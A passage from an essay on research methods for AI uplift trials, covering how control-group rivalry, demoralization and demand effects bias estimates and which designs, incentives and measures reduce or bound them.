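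The ten people without a technical background alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, so they could compare the two directly. Someone who has just finished a task with AI may find the next one pointless without it and give up early. Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little financial reason to persist.

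Discouragement among the controls is unlikely to explain the whole difference. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it scored 5%, and experts without AI scored 22%. Low effort among the controls could not have caused the AI group to outscore the experts. The comparison with experts is imperfect because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

People with AI were more confident than controls throughout the tasks. Their written responses also showed more frustration, as rated by a language model that was not told which group each response came from. If controls had resented not having AI, they would have shown more frustration than the AI group. But responses from the AI group often contained text written by AI, so the ratings may partly reflect the chatbot's writing rather than the person's mood.

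In this study, people who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, and the models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them, so over-reliance does not seem to have been the main problem. Encouraging participants to use AI would therefore probably raise their scores. In METR's first trial, similar encouragement might have slowed developers down, because they often had better knowledge of their projects than the AI had. Such encouragement can bias a trial in either direction, depending on whether the AI or the participant is better at the task.

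#### Questions about expectations

The trials differ in what researchers told participants about AI, how they paid them and what they asked them to judge.

| Trial | Instructions on using AI | Pay | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Use it freely | Hourly, with a bonus for completing the protocol | How much AI helped or would have helped |
| Becker and colleagues | Use it as much or as little as is helpful | $150 an hour | How much AI would change, and had changed, their speed |
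| Los Alamos pilot | Encouraged to use deep research mode | Not reported | Whether they were stuck |
| Computer-based study | Encouraged to use AI | Hourly without performance rewards, for most people doing written tasks | Confidence in their answers |

None of these judgments shows what participants thought the researchers wanted. Becker and colleagues came closest by asking developers what effect they had expected AI to have and why. But a developer can expect AI to help without thinking that METR hopes it will. To detect hypothesis guessing, the researchers would also have needed to ask developers what result they thought METR wanted.

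AI companies also run uplift trials before releasing models and describe them in system cards, their published reports on a model's abilities and risks. According to the computer-based study, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 with novices and found a notable uplift in work related to acquiring bioweapons. That result was part of why Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

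Some earlier uplift trials had only 8 to 10 participants, according to the computer-based study. In trials that small, as in the Los Alamos pilot, one control participant giving up could change the result considerably.

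## Trial designs that reduce these reactions

Researchers usually can't hide the lack of AI from control participants, but they can change what they tell participants about the trial, what they give the control group instead of AI, and how pay depends on results. The best protection is to give everyone a working AI and hide which model it is, but that design measures the gain from one model over another, not the gain from AI over no AI.

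*Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* reviews methods for reducing demand effects, using Corneille and Lush's framework of hypothesis, motivation and strategy. In an uplift trial, neutral wording and concealment make it harder for participants to form a hypothesis, pay can change their motivation to act on it, and objective scoring limits the strategies they can use. Rivalry and resentment need other measures, such as promising the control group access to the AI later.

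### Neutral wording and equal treatment

Researchers could write in a recruitment notice, "We are studying how beginners learn laboratory methods with different resources. Chance will decide which resources you can use," instead of heading it "Can AI turn beginners into biologists?" The consent form could add, truthfully, that AI has helped beginners in some studies and not in others. This wording is easy to adopt and should weaken both hypothesis guessing and expectancy effects. But participants assigned to work without AI would still know they don't have it, and they may already have firm opinions about chatbots.

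Instructions about using the AI can also influence participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned AI for more than 80% of tasks. Participants who are told about this threshold may use AI where it doesn't help. Some of METR's developers did so without being given a threshold. Researchers can leave the threshold out of the instructions and apply it only in their analysis.

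What staff say to participants can undo neutral wording. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of a researcher enthusiastic about AI who introduces the study more thoroughly to the AI group than to the controls. A script prevents this by setting what staff say when they introduce a task or someone asks for help. The guidelines also recommend a designated contact person, prepared answers and a record of all communication with participants.

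Observers in a laboratory can't always follow a script, because they must step in when someone is in danger. If one group makes more dangerous mistakes, its members will get more attention. The AI group may also need more technical help. Researchers can give everyone the same fixed check-ins, send software problems to a technician outside the laboratory, and record how much other contact each group has with staff.

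Training is harder to design. After interviewing people who run uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues warn that a course given only to the AI group might also teach its members some biology. They suggest training both groups, as Active Site did, but this shows the control group what they will be missing. One compromise is a single course that spends as much time on searching the scientific literature as on AI, so that everyone learns something they can use.

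### Withholding the purpose of a misuse trial

Researchers can withhold part of a trial's purpose, such as the result they expect. Or they can give participants a cover story, a false account of the purpose, and explain the truth in a debriefing. Both methods aim to reduce demand effects, but participants can still form their own theories about what the trial is testing.

A cover story is hard to maintain in an uplift trial. Researchers could tell control participants that the study is about how people learn from websites and videos, but a ban on chatbots would make some suspicious. Participants who discover the lie halfway through an eight-week trial may stop trusting the staff or try to spoil the results.

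Ethics rules also limit what researchers can conceal. In the United States, the Common Rule, which covers federally funded research, lets an ethics board approve a consent process that omits information only if the study poses minimal risk, the research would be impracticable without the omission, and the omission does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also provide the missing information afterward when appropriate. A written planning exercise may well qualify as minimal risk, but a board might decide that eight weeks of laboratory work by beginners does not.

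*Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to get ethics board approval for any deception and to debrief participants. It also advises telling participants that AI is involved and that their interactions are being recorded, so a trial that followed it could not hide AI altogether.

The Common Rule also requires researchers to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Some people would refuse to help with research related to bioweapons, even research meant to prevent their use, and others would not want to work for an AI company, so researchers would find it hard to justify hiding the subject of a misuse trial or who is paying for it. They have a better case for withholding the direction of their prediction, the names of the models or the exact scoring rules, because few people would refuse to take part over these details. Researchers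 can also ask participants to agree beforehand to not being told everything until the end.

Debriefing needs more care in a misuse trial than in most psychology experiments. If researchers explained everything, they might teach hundreds of beginners which harmless task stands in for which step of building a virus. They can instead explain the purpose in general terms and let the ethics board review the rest. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend consulting an expert advisory board when planning laboratory trials.

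*Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a study of whether people notice when a choice they made is misreported to them, illustrates the usual safeguards. Participants received a full written explanation of the manipulation and could withdraw their data, and the researchers paid them either way. In an uplift trial, the right to withdraw data could bias the results. If controls who did badly are more likely to withdraw their data, the control group will look more successful than it was. Debriefed participants could also tell later ones what to expect, so researchers may need to delay debriefing until everyone has finished.

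### Hiding which model participants have

If both groups use working models through the same interface, researchers can hide which model each group has. Participants then have the same expectations on average, and nobody has to do without AI. This design therefore reduces demand effects, expectancy effects, rivalry and demoralization.

Alyakin, Stryker and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models*, compared GPT-4o with CNS-Obsidian, a model they had trained on neurosurgery journals. For three months, neurosurgery residents at a large medical center could ask for possible diagnoses through a web chat, and one of the two models, chosen at random, answered. The residents rated the answer helpful in 41% of the 32 chats with CNS-Obsidian and 58% of the 38 chats with GPT-4o.

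Alyakin and colleagues conclude that their model, CNS-Obsidian, was not inferior to GPT-4o, because the difference was not statistically significant. But with so few chats, the 17-point gap is uncertain by about 23 points either way, so CNS-Obsidian could have been much worse. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because GPT-4o gave longer lists of diagnoses in a more conversational tone, and residents who used the chat several times might have learned to tell the models apart.

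Speed, formatting and refusals can also reveal which model a participant is using. Researchers can have both models answer in the same format and add delays to the faster one, but these changes may make the models more or less useful than the versions people would use in practice. The problem is smaller if the groups use the same model with different instructions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three versions of an assistant in the Google Health App that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The screens were identical, so only the assistant's replies could reveal the difference.

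#### What the comparison leaves out

The gain from a new model over no AI has two parts:

new model − no AI = (new model − older model) + (older model − no AI)

Blinding participants to which model they are using protects the estimate of the first difference on the right-hand side but does not estimate the second, which can be most of the total.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. On tasks that involved analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Grades with AI stayed around 4.35 regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. A comparison of two of these models would therefore probably have shown no difference in quality, even though people with AI scored 0.82 points higher than people without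 it.

Without a person involved, the weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest scored above 6. Merali suggests that people improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. Greater effort among people who had any AI could also have contributed to a gain that was the same for every model. Comparing the models with each other can't show how much effort contributed, because people in all of those groups had AI.

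The choice of outcome also matters. In the same experiment, each additional year of model progress reduced the time people took by about 8%, so comparing an old model with a new one could have shown a gain in speed.

Merali (2024) reported a similar experiment with 300 translators, also under the title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. He estimated that models the size of those used in two earlier studies by other researchers would provide 55% and 73% of the gain from the largest model he tested. If so, a trial comparing the largest model with one of these, rather than with no AI, would measure only 45% or 27% of the largest model's gain.

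#### When this is the right question

If an older model is already public, a malicious beginner can use it whether or not the developer releases the new one. The developer therefore needs to know the difference between the models, as in the Beam trial. But a series of such trials can hide a large overall change. If each of five new models adds 3 percentage points to beginners' success rate, each release looks minor compared with the one before, but together they add 15 points. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

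Detecting small differences also requires large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 385 people in each group. For a rise from 47% to 50%, they need about 4,350.

### Sham AI and other resources for the control group

To estimate the gain over no AI while keeping participants blinded, researchers would have to give the control group a sham chatbot. A sham procedure worked in the colonoscopy trial, but a sham chatbot is much easier to detect. A participant with only a 2% chance of noticing in each session has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98³⁹) of noticing over the 39 sessions of the Active Site trial. If the chance is 10% per session, she will almost certainly notice.

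A control participant who discovers that her AI is a sham may be angrier than one who knew from the start that she would have no AI. A sham that gives wrong instructions is also unsafe in a laboratory. Using a weaker working model instead avoids both problems, but the trial then becomes a comparison of two models again.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving controls a placeholder interface with the same layout but the AI features disabled. This keeps differences in screen design from affecting the result, but it doesn't blind anyone. A disabled chat window could even remind control participants every day of what they are missing. A working search box in the same place would be less provocative.

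Control participants may resent their assignment less if they get something else they want, such as a paid video course or messages from a human tutor. But the more useful the alternative is, the more it changes what the trial measures. Suppose the AI group's success rate is 50%, and a tutor raises the control group's rate from 40% to 44%. The measured uplift falls from 10 points to 6. The 6 points are AI's advantage over a tutor, but for an attacker without a tutor, the relevant figure is the 10-point advantage over ordinary internet access.

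A reward unrelated to the task, such as a museum pass, avoids this problem, but it may do little to reduce resentment because it doesn't make the work easier.

### Later access and crossover

Researchers can promise the control group access to the AI after the last measurement. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this on ethical grounds, and the promise may also reduce resentment. It will mean little if the AI is a public chatbot that participants can already use. In that case, a free subscription or a course might be more attractive. In a misuse trial, researchers may have removed a model's safeguards to test its full ability, and they should not give participants that version as a reward.

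Companies sometimes create a similar comparison by accident when they release a product in stages. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often do this because they can't give the product to everyone at once. People waiting for it may not think of themselves as a control group, so they have less reason to compete or give up. But a staged release is less reliable than a randomized trial unless people are randomly chosen to go first. It is also unsuitable for measuring misuse, because researchers can't let real users attempt harmful tasks.

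In a crossover trial, each participant works with AI in one period and without it in another, in random order, so nobody is denied AI for the whole trial. Comparing each participant's two results also removes much of the random variation. If the correlation between the two results is 0.5, a crossover trial needs only a quarter as many participants as a trial with two separate groups.

However, what people learn in one period affects the next. Suppose AI adds τ to a result while people have it, and having had AI earlier adds λ to their later work without it. If nothing else carries over, the average difference between a person's results with and without AI is

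τ − λ/2

Only half of λ appears in the estimate because only the people who had AI first carry anything over into their period without it. If τ is 10 points and λ is 8, the measured uplift is 6. If people miss the AI and stop trying, λ is negative. With the same τ and a λ of −8, the measured uplift is 14.

Participants in a crossover trial keep the skills they learn in the first period, such as how to culture cells, so a break between periods doesn't prevent carry-over as it can in a drug trial. Crossover therefore better suits short, separate tasks that teach little, though even then participants can easily see what the researchers are comparing. Researchers can avoid carry-over by analyzing only the first period, but then they lose the advantage of needing fewer participants.

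### Separate sites and consent after random assignment

Nora may be less bothered by the AI group if she never meets its members. Researchers can keep the groups apart by assigning whole sites to one group or by having the groups use the same laboratory at different times. Paskov and colleagues mention staggered schedules and recruiting from scattered places as ways to stop participants from passing AI advice to the control group. McCaslin and colleagues warn that recruiting everyone from one organization makes such sharing easier.

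Assigning whole sites requires more participants than assigning individuals, because people at the same site share staff, equipment and local conditions, so their results are correlated. With m people at each site and a correlation of r between their results, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. At 20 people per site and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so 200 people provide about as much information as 103 people assigned individually.

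Putting the groups in separate rooms of one building also carries a risk of contamination. McCaslin and colleagues point out that one participant can contaminate a shared laboratory hood and ruin other people's samples. The damage can affect both groups if they share the hood, but if each group has its own, an accident harms only one group's results and may look like an effect of AI. Having the groups use the same room on different days avoids some of this, provided staff clean it between sessions.

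Rivalry can still arise under site assignment if the consent form tells everyone about both groups. To avoid this, researchers could use a version of the Zelen design, in which they randomize people before asking for consent and describe to each person only the condition they would join. Control participants might then never learn that anyone else has AI, so they would have less reason to compete or feel deprived.

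The main statistical problem is that people may refuse at different rates in the two groups. If researchers invite 200 people to each group, perhaps 120 will accept the offer with AI and 80 the one without. Those 80 may be unusually keen on laboratory work, in which case the groups are no longer comparable and the uplift looks too small. Medical researchers can often use medical records to keep people who refuse a treatment in the analysis, but someone who refuses to join an uplift trial produces no result to analyze.

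The design also depends on withholding information that participants might want before agreeing to take part. An ethics board may find this harder to accept than withholding the predicted result. One conversation between participants or one social media post could also reveal that the other group exists.

### Pay, compliance and rule-breaking

McCaslin and colleagues think incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance. They recommend paying participants enough to make them about as motivated as the determined people a misuse trial is meant to represent, for example with an hourly rate suited to their skills plus bonuses for reaching milestones. With performance bonuses, participants also lose money if they fail on purpose, hold back to please the researchers or give up. If everyone is already working hard for the money, rivalry can't increase their effort as much.

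Participants with AI can earn more than the control group even when the same pay rule applies to everyone. In the 2025 experiment, Merali offered every participant $15 for each acceptable task and another $15 for a grade of at least 5 out of 7. Participants with AI earned $1.79 a minute, and those without it earned $0.73. A control participant who expects this gap has another reason to feel unfairly treated.

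Small bonuses for many separate steps would help, because controls could earn some of them without completing a whole task. Another option is to reward the best quarter of each group, so that both groups have the same chance of a reward and controls compete with one another rather than with people who have AI. This also discourages participants from sharing advice, but those who fall behind may give up.

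Bonuses also give control participants a reason to use a chatbot secretly. McCaslin and colleagues note that participants may do this after hours, outside the testing environment. Paskov and colleagues write that incentives can imitate real motives but also encourage cheating. Participants may find other shortcuts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a few discovered that some test questions were posted in full online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply. Trusting them would have been riskier if correct answers had earned a bonus.

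#### Detecting and handling violations

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends tracking AI use with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. Monitoring is also a form of observation, so researchers should apply it equally to both groups. Restricted laptops and blocked websites make violations harder, but participants can still use their own phones. Several experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues preferred giving participants incentives to follow the rules rather than relying only on surveillance. Some also suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit violations without penalty.

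Excluding everyone who admits to cheating can make the groups less comparable, because people who cheat may have been struggling or unusually ambitious. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends an intention-to-treat analysis as the main result, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterward. As a check, it suggests estimating the effect on people who use AI only if assigned to it.

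Suppose AI raises success by 10 percentage points, everyone in the AI group uses it, and 30% of controls use it secretly. The intention-to-treat result is then 7 points. Dividing by the difference in AI use between the groups recovers the effect of AI:

7 / (1 − 0.3) = 10

This calculation assumes that assignment affects results only by changing who uses AI, and rivalry violates that assumption. If rivalry has also reduced the measured difference by 2 points, the calculation gives 5 / 0.7, or about 7 points. Dividing by 0.7 increases the error from 2 points to nearly 3.

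### Objective outcomes and blinded assessors

If researchers can't use an objective outcome, such as a count of living cells, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends assessors who have no other role in the study, do not know which group each participant was in, and see the work in random order without identifying details. It also recommends checking that assessors agree. Merali used three graders for each translation and paid them more if their grades were close to the average. This encourages careful grading but also rewards graders for guessing what the others will think.

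AI-like phrasing in written work can reveal which group a participant was in. Researchers can reduce this by having someone outside the trial convert every plan into the same short form, although this takes time and may remove useful detail. It is easier to hide which group produced a sample of cells, because the sample has no writing style.

To see why a blinded assessor can't correct for a participant's effort, suppose the recorded score is

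Y(a, b) + g

where Y(a, b) is the participant's actual result and g is the assessor's generosity. Blinding makes g the same on average in both groups but leaves the participant's reaction, b, unchanged. If discouragement has reduced the control group's success rate from 40% to 34%, a perfectly fair assessor will record 34%.

### A plan for one trial

Suppose researchers want to know how much a new model helps beginners with harmless laboratory tasks, compared with an older public model and with no AI. They could use three groups and combine several of these measures.

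The notice says that the study is about learning laboratory methods with different resources. The consent form states that the results will help assess the risk of misuse, that some participants will not have access to AI, and that the researchers will record what everyone does on the study computers. Participants agree not to be told the predicted results or the models' names until the trial ends. Before being randomly assigned to groups, they all take a test of their existing skills and a course that covers both literature searches and AI.

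The two AI groups use the same interface, and both models follow the same formatting rules. The controls have a search page instead. The control group and the combined AI groups use the same laboratory on alternating days, and the days rotate so that neither always works on Mondays. The staff can work out from this schedule who has AI. The researchers accept this to keep the groups apart, and use scripts and contact records to limit its effects. The staff don't know which AI users have the new model.

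Every participant receives hourly pay, a small bonus for each completed step, and a free AI subscription after the last session. Participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing money. Assessors who never enter the laboratory check coded samples. The main outcome is the number of steps completed, and the main analysis keeps everyone in their original group.

With 170 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations at the strict threshold of p < 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims. The three groups would total 510 people, more than three times as many as in the Active Site trial. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two models, the researchers would need about 670 people in each group.

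The plan uses no cover story, because participants should know that the trial concerns misuse. It also avoids a crossover design, because participants gain lasting skills from the tasks. The comparison between models is well protected from these reactions, but the comparison with no AI still includes any effect of how controls feel about not having it.

The table shows how each design is likely to affect participants' reactions. A dash means little or no effect.

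| Design | Demand effects | Expectancy effects | Rivalry and demoralization | Over-reliance | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording and scripts | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces slightly | May reduce | Can't hide the groups |
| Withheld purpose or cover story | Reduces | – | – | – | Ethics approval and debriefing |
| Two models, one interface | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | – | No estimate of AI over no AI |
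| Sham AI | Reduces until noticed | Reduces until noticed | May increase once noticed | May increase | Deception and wrong advice |
| Attractive alternative for controls | – | May reduce | Reduces | – | Changes the comparison |
| Later access | – | – | Reduces | – | Weak if the AI is already public |
| Crossover | May increase | – | May reduce or increase | – | Carry-over |
| Separate sites | – | – | May reduce | – | More participants |
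| Consent after random assignment | Reduces | – | Reduces | – | Unequal refusal and concealment |
| Performance pay | Reduces | – | Reduces demoralization | – | Temptation to cheat |
| Blinded assessors | – | – | – | – | Prevents only biased scoring |

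## Measuring what remains and bounding its effect

Control participants usually know that they have no AI, even in a well-designed uplift trial. Researchers can look for reactions to that knowledge by asking participants what they believed and recording how hard they worked. They can also deliberately give participants cues about the expected result and measure the response. Questions are easy to ask, but some people don't answer them fully, and the answers can't show that a belief changed anyone's result. Adding cues can reveal such an effect, but detecting a modest one would require a trial much larger than Active Site's.

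### Open questions about the aim

At the end of a trial, researchers can ask each participant, "What do you think this study was trying to find out?" An open question works better than a list of possible aims, because a list reveals the real aim. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, advised also asking participants what they think the investigator hopes to find and how they think other people would have reacted. The last question may be especially useful in an uplift trial, because a control participant who won't admit that she stopped trying may be willing to say that others in her position did.

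In a misuse trial, researchers should ask participants separately what they think the researchers expect, what they think the researchers hope for, and what they themselves expect. A participant may think the researchers expect AI to help beginners but hope it doesn't, and have no opinion of their own. Someone who doesn't know which group each participant was in should then classify the answers.

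Interviews are most useful when they suggest something to test. A 1952 laboratory study of lie detection found that people became harder to catch after researchers told them the machine had detected their lies, but interrogators' experience suggested the opposite. Orne and a colleague repeated the study and interviewed the students afterward. Many believed that only habitual liars could beat the machine, so unlike real suspects, they wanted to be caught.

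The pair then told some students that habitual liars could fool the machine and others that intelligent, mature people could. Students who were told they had got the result they hoped for, whether fooling the machine or being caught, gave weaker skin responses in the next round and became harder to detect. Their beliefs about the test had changed a bodily response that researchers often assume people can't control. Orne got the idea from the interviews but needed an experiment to show the effect.

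### Why suspicion questions miss people

Orne called the usual weakness of these interviews a "pact of ignorance". A participant who has seen through a deception knows that admitting it may disqualify her and waste the time she has spent. The experimenter would then have to replace her, so he doesn't want to question her too closely either.

Both sides have more to lose in an eight-week trial. Nora might fear losing her completion bonus if she admitted she had given up, and researchers who had paid her for 39 sessions would be reluctant to drop her results. The researchers can weaken the pact by promising that no answer will affect anyone's pay and by keeping everyone in the main analysis. Orne also suggested using a different interviewer, as long as that person doesn't seem to be evaluating the experimenter. Otherwise participants may try to make the experimenter look good.

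In *The good-subject effect*, a confederate told all the participants the supposed hypothesis in advance, so the researchers knew what the suspicion questions should uncover. Their results suggested that such questions may fail to measure what participants already know. Klein and his co-authors (2012) cite this result and a similar one from a 1973 experiment in which participants knew beforehand that the experimenter intended to deceive them.

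Some participants also can't describe what influenced them. Orne thought that cues people notice only dimly may affect them most. Other participants work out the aim in the last week or during the interview, and report a belief that came too late to change their work. Orne proposed stopping participants at different points in the experiment and interviewing them then. He advised against letting them continue afterward, because detailed questions would draw their attention to the aim.

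Few uplift trials are large enough to lose participants this way. A compromise would be to ask a small, randomly chosen set of participants one open question each week and check whether their later results differ from everyone else's.

### Rubin's awareness scale

*The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis Scale* (Rubin, 2016) describes a quicker measure. Participants rate four statements, including "I knew what the researchers were investigating in this research," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Low scores can help researchers answer the objection that demand characteristics caused their results.

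Rubin's survey of published research that used the scale found good internal reliability, meaning that people who agree with one of its statements tend to agree with the others. It also found that participants are generally not very aware of the hypothesis. Uplift trials are probably an exception, because almost everyone who had read a consent form about AI and used a laptop that blocks chatbots would agree that they knew what the researchers were investigating. If nearly all the scores are 6 or 7, researchers can't usefully compare aware participants with unaware ones.

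The sample statement also measures how sure participants are of their guess, not whether it is right. Someone wrongly convinced that the researchers want to prove AI harmless could score as high as someone who guessed the actual prediction, so researchers also need to ask an open question about what the study predicts.

Researchers can't tell from a correct guess how strongly a participant will act on it. De Quidt and colleagues asked participants which result the researchers wanted. Telling participants what the researchers expected and asking them for a favor changed their answers by similar amounts, but the favor request changed their behavior far more.

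### Expectations before and after the draw

Researchers can tell whether random assignment itself encouraged or discouraged participants by collecting expectation ratings before and after it. Before assignment, each participant estimates her chance of completing the task with AI and without it. Immediately afterward, she estimates her chance again for the group she has joined.

Suppose the average estimates before the draw are 60% with AI and 45% without it. Afterward, the AI group still says 60% but the controls say 35%. The controls have not yet started work, so a failed procedure can't explain the fall. Losing the draw probably lowered their confidence. If the researchers had waited until the second week, the same fall could have come from bad results.

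A drawback of the early questions is that they prompt everyone to compare working with AI to working without it. Both groups answer them before anyone knows who will get the AI, so the questions can't make the groups different at the start. But they might make people more disappointed to be assigned to work without AI.

Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean worse work, so researchers also need to measure effort. Active Site did this with daily workload ratings, but started only after the draw. Collecting the same ratings during the shared training course would provide a baseline for each person. Researchers can compare the ratings with measures that aren't self-reported, such as hours in the laboratory and the number of attempts after a failure. At the end, they could ask controls how much they agree with the statements "I wanted to show I could manage without AI" and "There seemed little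 point in trying".

A difference in effort between the groups is hard to interpret, because AI changes how much work a task takes. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same short task just after announcing the groups, before anyone has used the AI. The task should be tedious enough that people differ in how long they persist. If controls stop sooner than the AI group by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the assignment, since nobody has had any help yet. The test would show only the first day's reaction, and someone in the control group might not become discouraged until, say, the fourth week.

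### Adjusting for beliefs can add bias

To try to remove the influence of participants' beliefs, researchers can reasonably adjust the statistical analysis for beliefs recorded before random assignment, because the assignment can't have changed them. Adjusting for beliefs recorded later can bias an estimate that was otherwise unbiased.

One reason is that results can cause beliefs, as when patients guess that they are on a placebo because they did not improve. Suppose each group has 100 people, AI raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, and confidence has no effect on anyone's work. At the end, participants say whether they had felt confident. In both groups, 80% of those who succeeded and 20% of those who failed say yes.

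| Answer | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had felt confident | 40 of 50 succeeded (80%) | 32 of 44 succeeded (73%) | 7 points |
| Had not felt confident | 10 of 50 succeeded (20%) | 8 of 56 succeeded (14%) | 6 points |

Among people who gave the same answer, the uplift averages only about 6 points. The adjustment has removed more than a third of a real effect, even though confidence caused none of it.

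Asking participants about their confidence halfway through, before anyone knows the final result, doesn't fully solve the problem. If having the AI makes people more confident, a control participant who is as confident as an AI user is probably more skilled, so adjusting for confidence makes the AI look less useful than it is. The adjustment would also remove any benefit the AI provides by making people confident.

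Researchers can still report how participants' beliefs and results varied together. Orne thought the best use of their answers about these beliefs was to identify cues to change in the next experiment.

### People who only imagine taking part

Orne also proposed a "non-experiment", in which researchers recruit people from the same population as the real participants, show them the room and equipment, and read them the instructions, without running the procedure. These people then fill in the questionnaires as if they had gone through it. Orne called them quasi-controls because their answers show what a participant could have guessed but don't measure the effect of the treatment.

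Before running the panic-button experiment with Scheibe, Orne's group had people imagine being in a sensory deprivation study, and their answers closely resembled the results of real studies. In 1967 Daryl Bem used a similar method to criticize research on cognitive dissonance, a theory about how people deal with conflicts between their beliefs and their actions. People who only read about the dissonance experiments produced much the same results as the original participants, even though the theory's supporters had said its predictions contradicted common sense.

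For an uplift trial, researchers could show 40 beginners the notice, the consent form and the laboratory, then ask half to imagine having the AI and half to imagine going without it. The beginners would rate how frustrated they would feel and say how many times they would repeat a failed procedure. If their answers matched those of the real participants, the real answers might reflect only what people assume about working with and without AI.

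But a match between the quasi-controls' responses and the trial's results would show only that participants could have guessed the expected result, not that they acted on the guess. For example, people who imagine taking a sleeping pill do badly on a test of concentration, but real sleeping pills also cause drowsiness. For a laboratory task such as culturing cells, quasi-controls can't produce results by imagining the work, although they can predict how many people will succeed.

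Orne was more comfortable with a result that quasi-controls fail to predict. The Active Site result partly fits this description, because forecasters expected the AI group to succeed more than twice as often as the controls, and it didn't. However, the forecasters were not beginners from the same population as the participants, and a surprising result doesn't rule out reactions such as over-reliance.

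Orne's other quasi-control was the simulator, who pretended to be hypnotized in front of an experimenter who didn't know which subjects were pretending. A control participant could likewise pretend to have an AI. This would show which questionnaire answers people can imitate, but not how much the AI improves their work.

### Bounding the effect of demand

None of these measures gives a number that researchers can compare with the measured uplift. De Quidt and colleagues proposed a way to get one. They deliberately push some participants toward higher results and others toward lower ones, then use the two sets of results as limits on what would have happened without any demand effect.

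In an uplift trial, the method would work like this:

1. Researchers randomly divide the AI group into two halves, and do the same with the control group.
2. They tell one half of each group that they expect people who see these instructions to do better than they normally would. They tell the other half that they expect people who see these instructions to do worse.
3. They calculate the average result in each of the four subgroups. Call these A⁺ and A⁻ for the AI group and C⁺ and C⁻ for the controls, where the sign shows the direction of the push.
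4. They compare the subgroups in opposite pairs to get the limits, or bounds, on the effect of AI.

lower bound = A⁻ − C⁺

upper bound = A⁺ − C⁻

If the hypothesis is that AI helps, the upper bound comes from people pushed toward it and the lower bound from people pushed away from it. The researchers expect each statement used to push people to influence those who read it, so the statements are not lies. Researchers can then calculate a confidence interval that includes both random error and uncertainty about demand.

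#### The assumptions

The method assumes that a statement meant to raise participants' performance doesn't lower it, and that one meant to lower it doesn't raise it. The bounds still hold if a few participants do the opposite of what the researchers want, but not if too many do. The added statement must also not change what participants think the task is.

The most important assumption is that each group's natural result lies between its two pushed results. This holds only if the added cue is at least as strong as the cues already in the study. De Quidt and colleagues derive the condition from a model of belief. Let s be what the study's own cues lead a participant to believe, from −1 (the researchers certainly want a low result) to 1 (they certainly want a high one). Let c be what the added cue would lead her to believe by itself. Her combined belief is

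(s + c) / (1 + sc)

Suppose s = 0.5, meaning she already suspects that the researchers want a high result. A strong downward cue of c = −0.8 gives −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. She now thinks they want a low result, and her work falls below its natural level, as the method requires. A weaker cue of c = −0.3 gives 0.2/0.85 ≈ 0.24. She still thinks they want a high result, so she does better than she naturally would, and the supposed lower limit is too high.

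An eight-week uplift trial may give participants a firmer idea of what the researchers want than a short online task does. One extra sentence might then be too weak to provide valid bounds. The method also deals only with beliefs about what the researchers want, so the bounds don't cover demoralization or rivalry.

#### What weak and strong cues did

De Quidt and colleagues tried the method in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 tasks, most of them economic games. They compared people pushed toward higher responses with people pushed toward lower ones. The two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations when the cue was a stated expectation (a weak cue) and 0.6 when it was a request for a favor (a strong cue). The differences ranged from about zero to 0.29 for weak cues and from 0.23 to 1.06 for strong cues.

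One task resembles an uplift trial more than the others because it measured work. People pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes and earned a point for each pair. Some received a cent per 100 points, while others received only their flat fee. The table shows average scores under the strong cue, rounded to the nearest ten points.

| Request | With performance pay | Without performance pay |
|---|---|---|
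| Work harder | 1,970 | 1,620 |
| None | 1,900 | 1,360 |
| Work less hard | 1,800 | 1,020 |

Performance pay raised scores by 541 points (0.69 standard deviations) when participants received no request about effort. The lower bound on this effect is 177 points (0.23 standard deviations), which is the difference between paid participants asked to work less hard and unpaid participants asked to work harder. The upper bound is 949 points (1.21 standard deviations). Because the lower bound is above zero, even strong demand could not account for the whole effect. The weak cue gave much narrower bounds of 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations.

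The strong request changed effort about 3.5 times as much when participants received no performance pay as when they did, which supports paying uplift trial participants for results. But in other tasks, people responded about equally whether their choices involved real or hypothetical money.

De Quidt and colleagues tested the first assumption by having about 1,000 people make the same decision twice, the second time after a strong request. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved the other way. Testing each person twice requires fewer participants because each person is compared with herself. The design would suit a short planning exercise but not cell culture, where people improve with practice.

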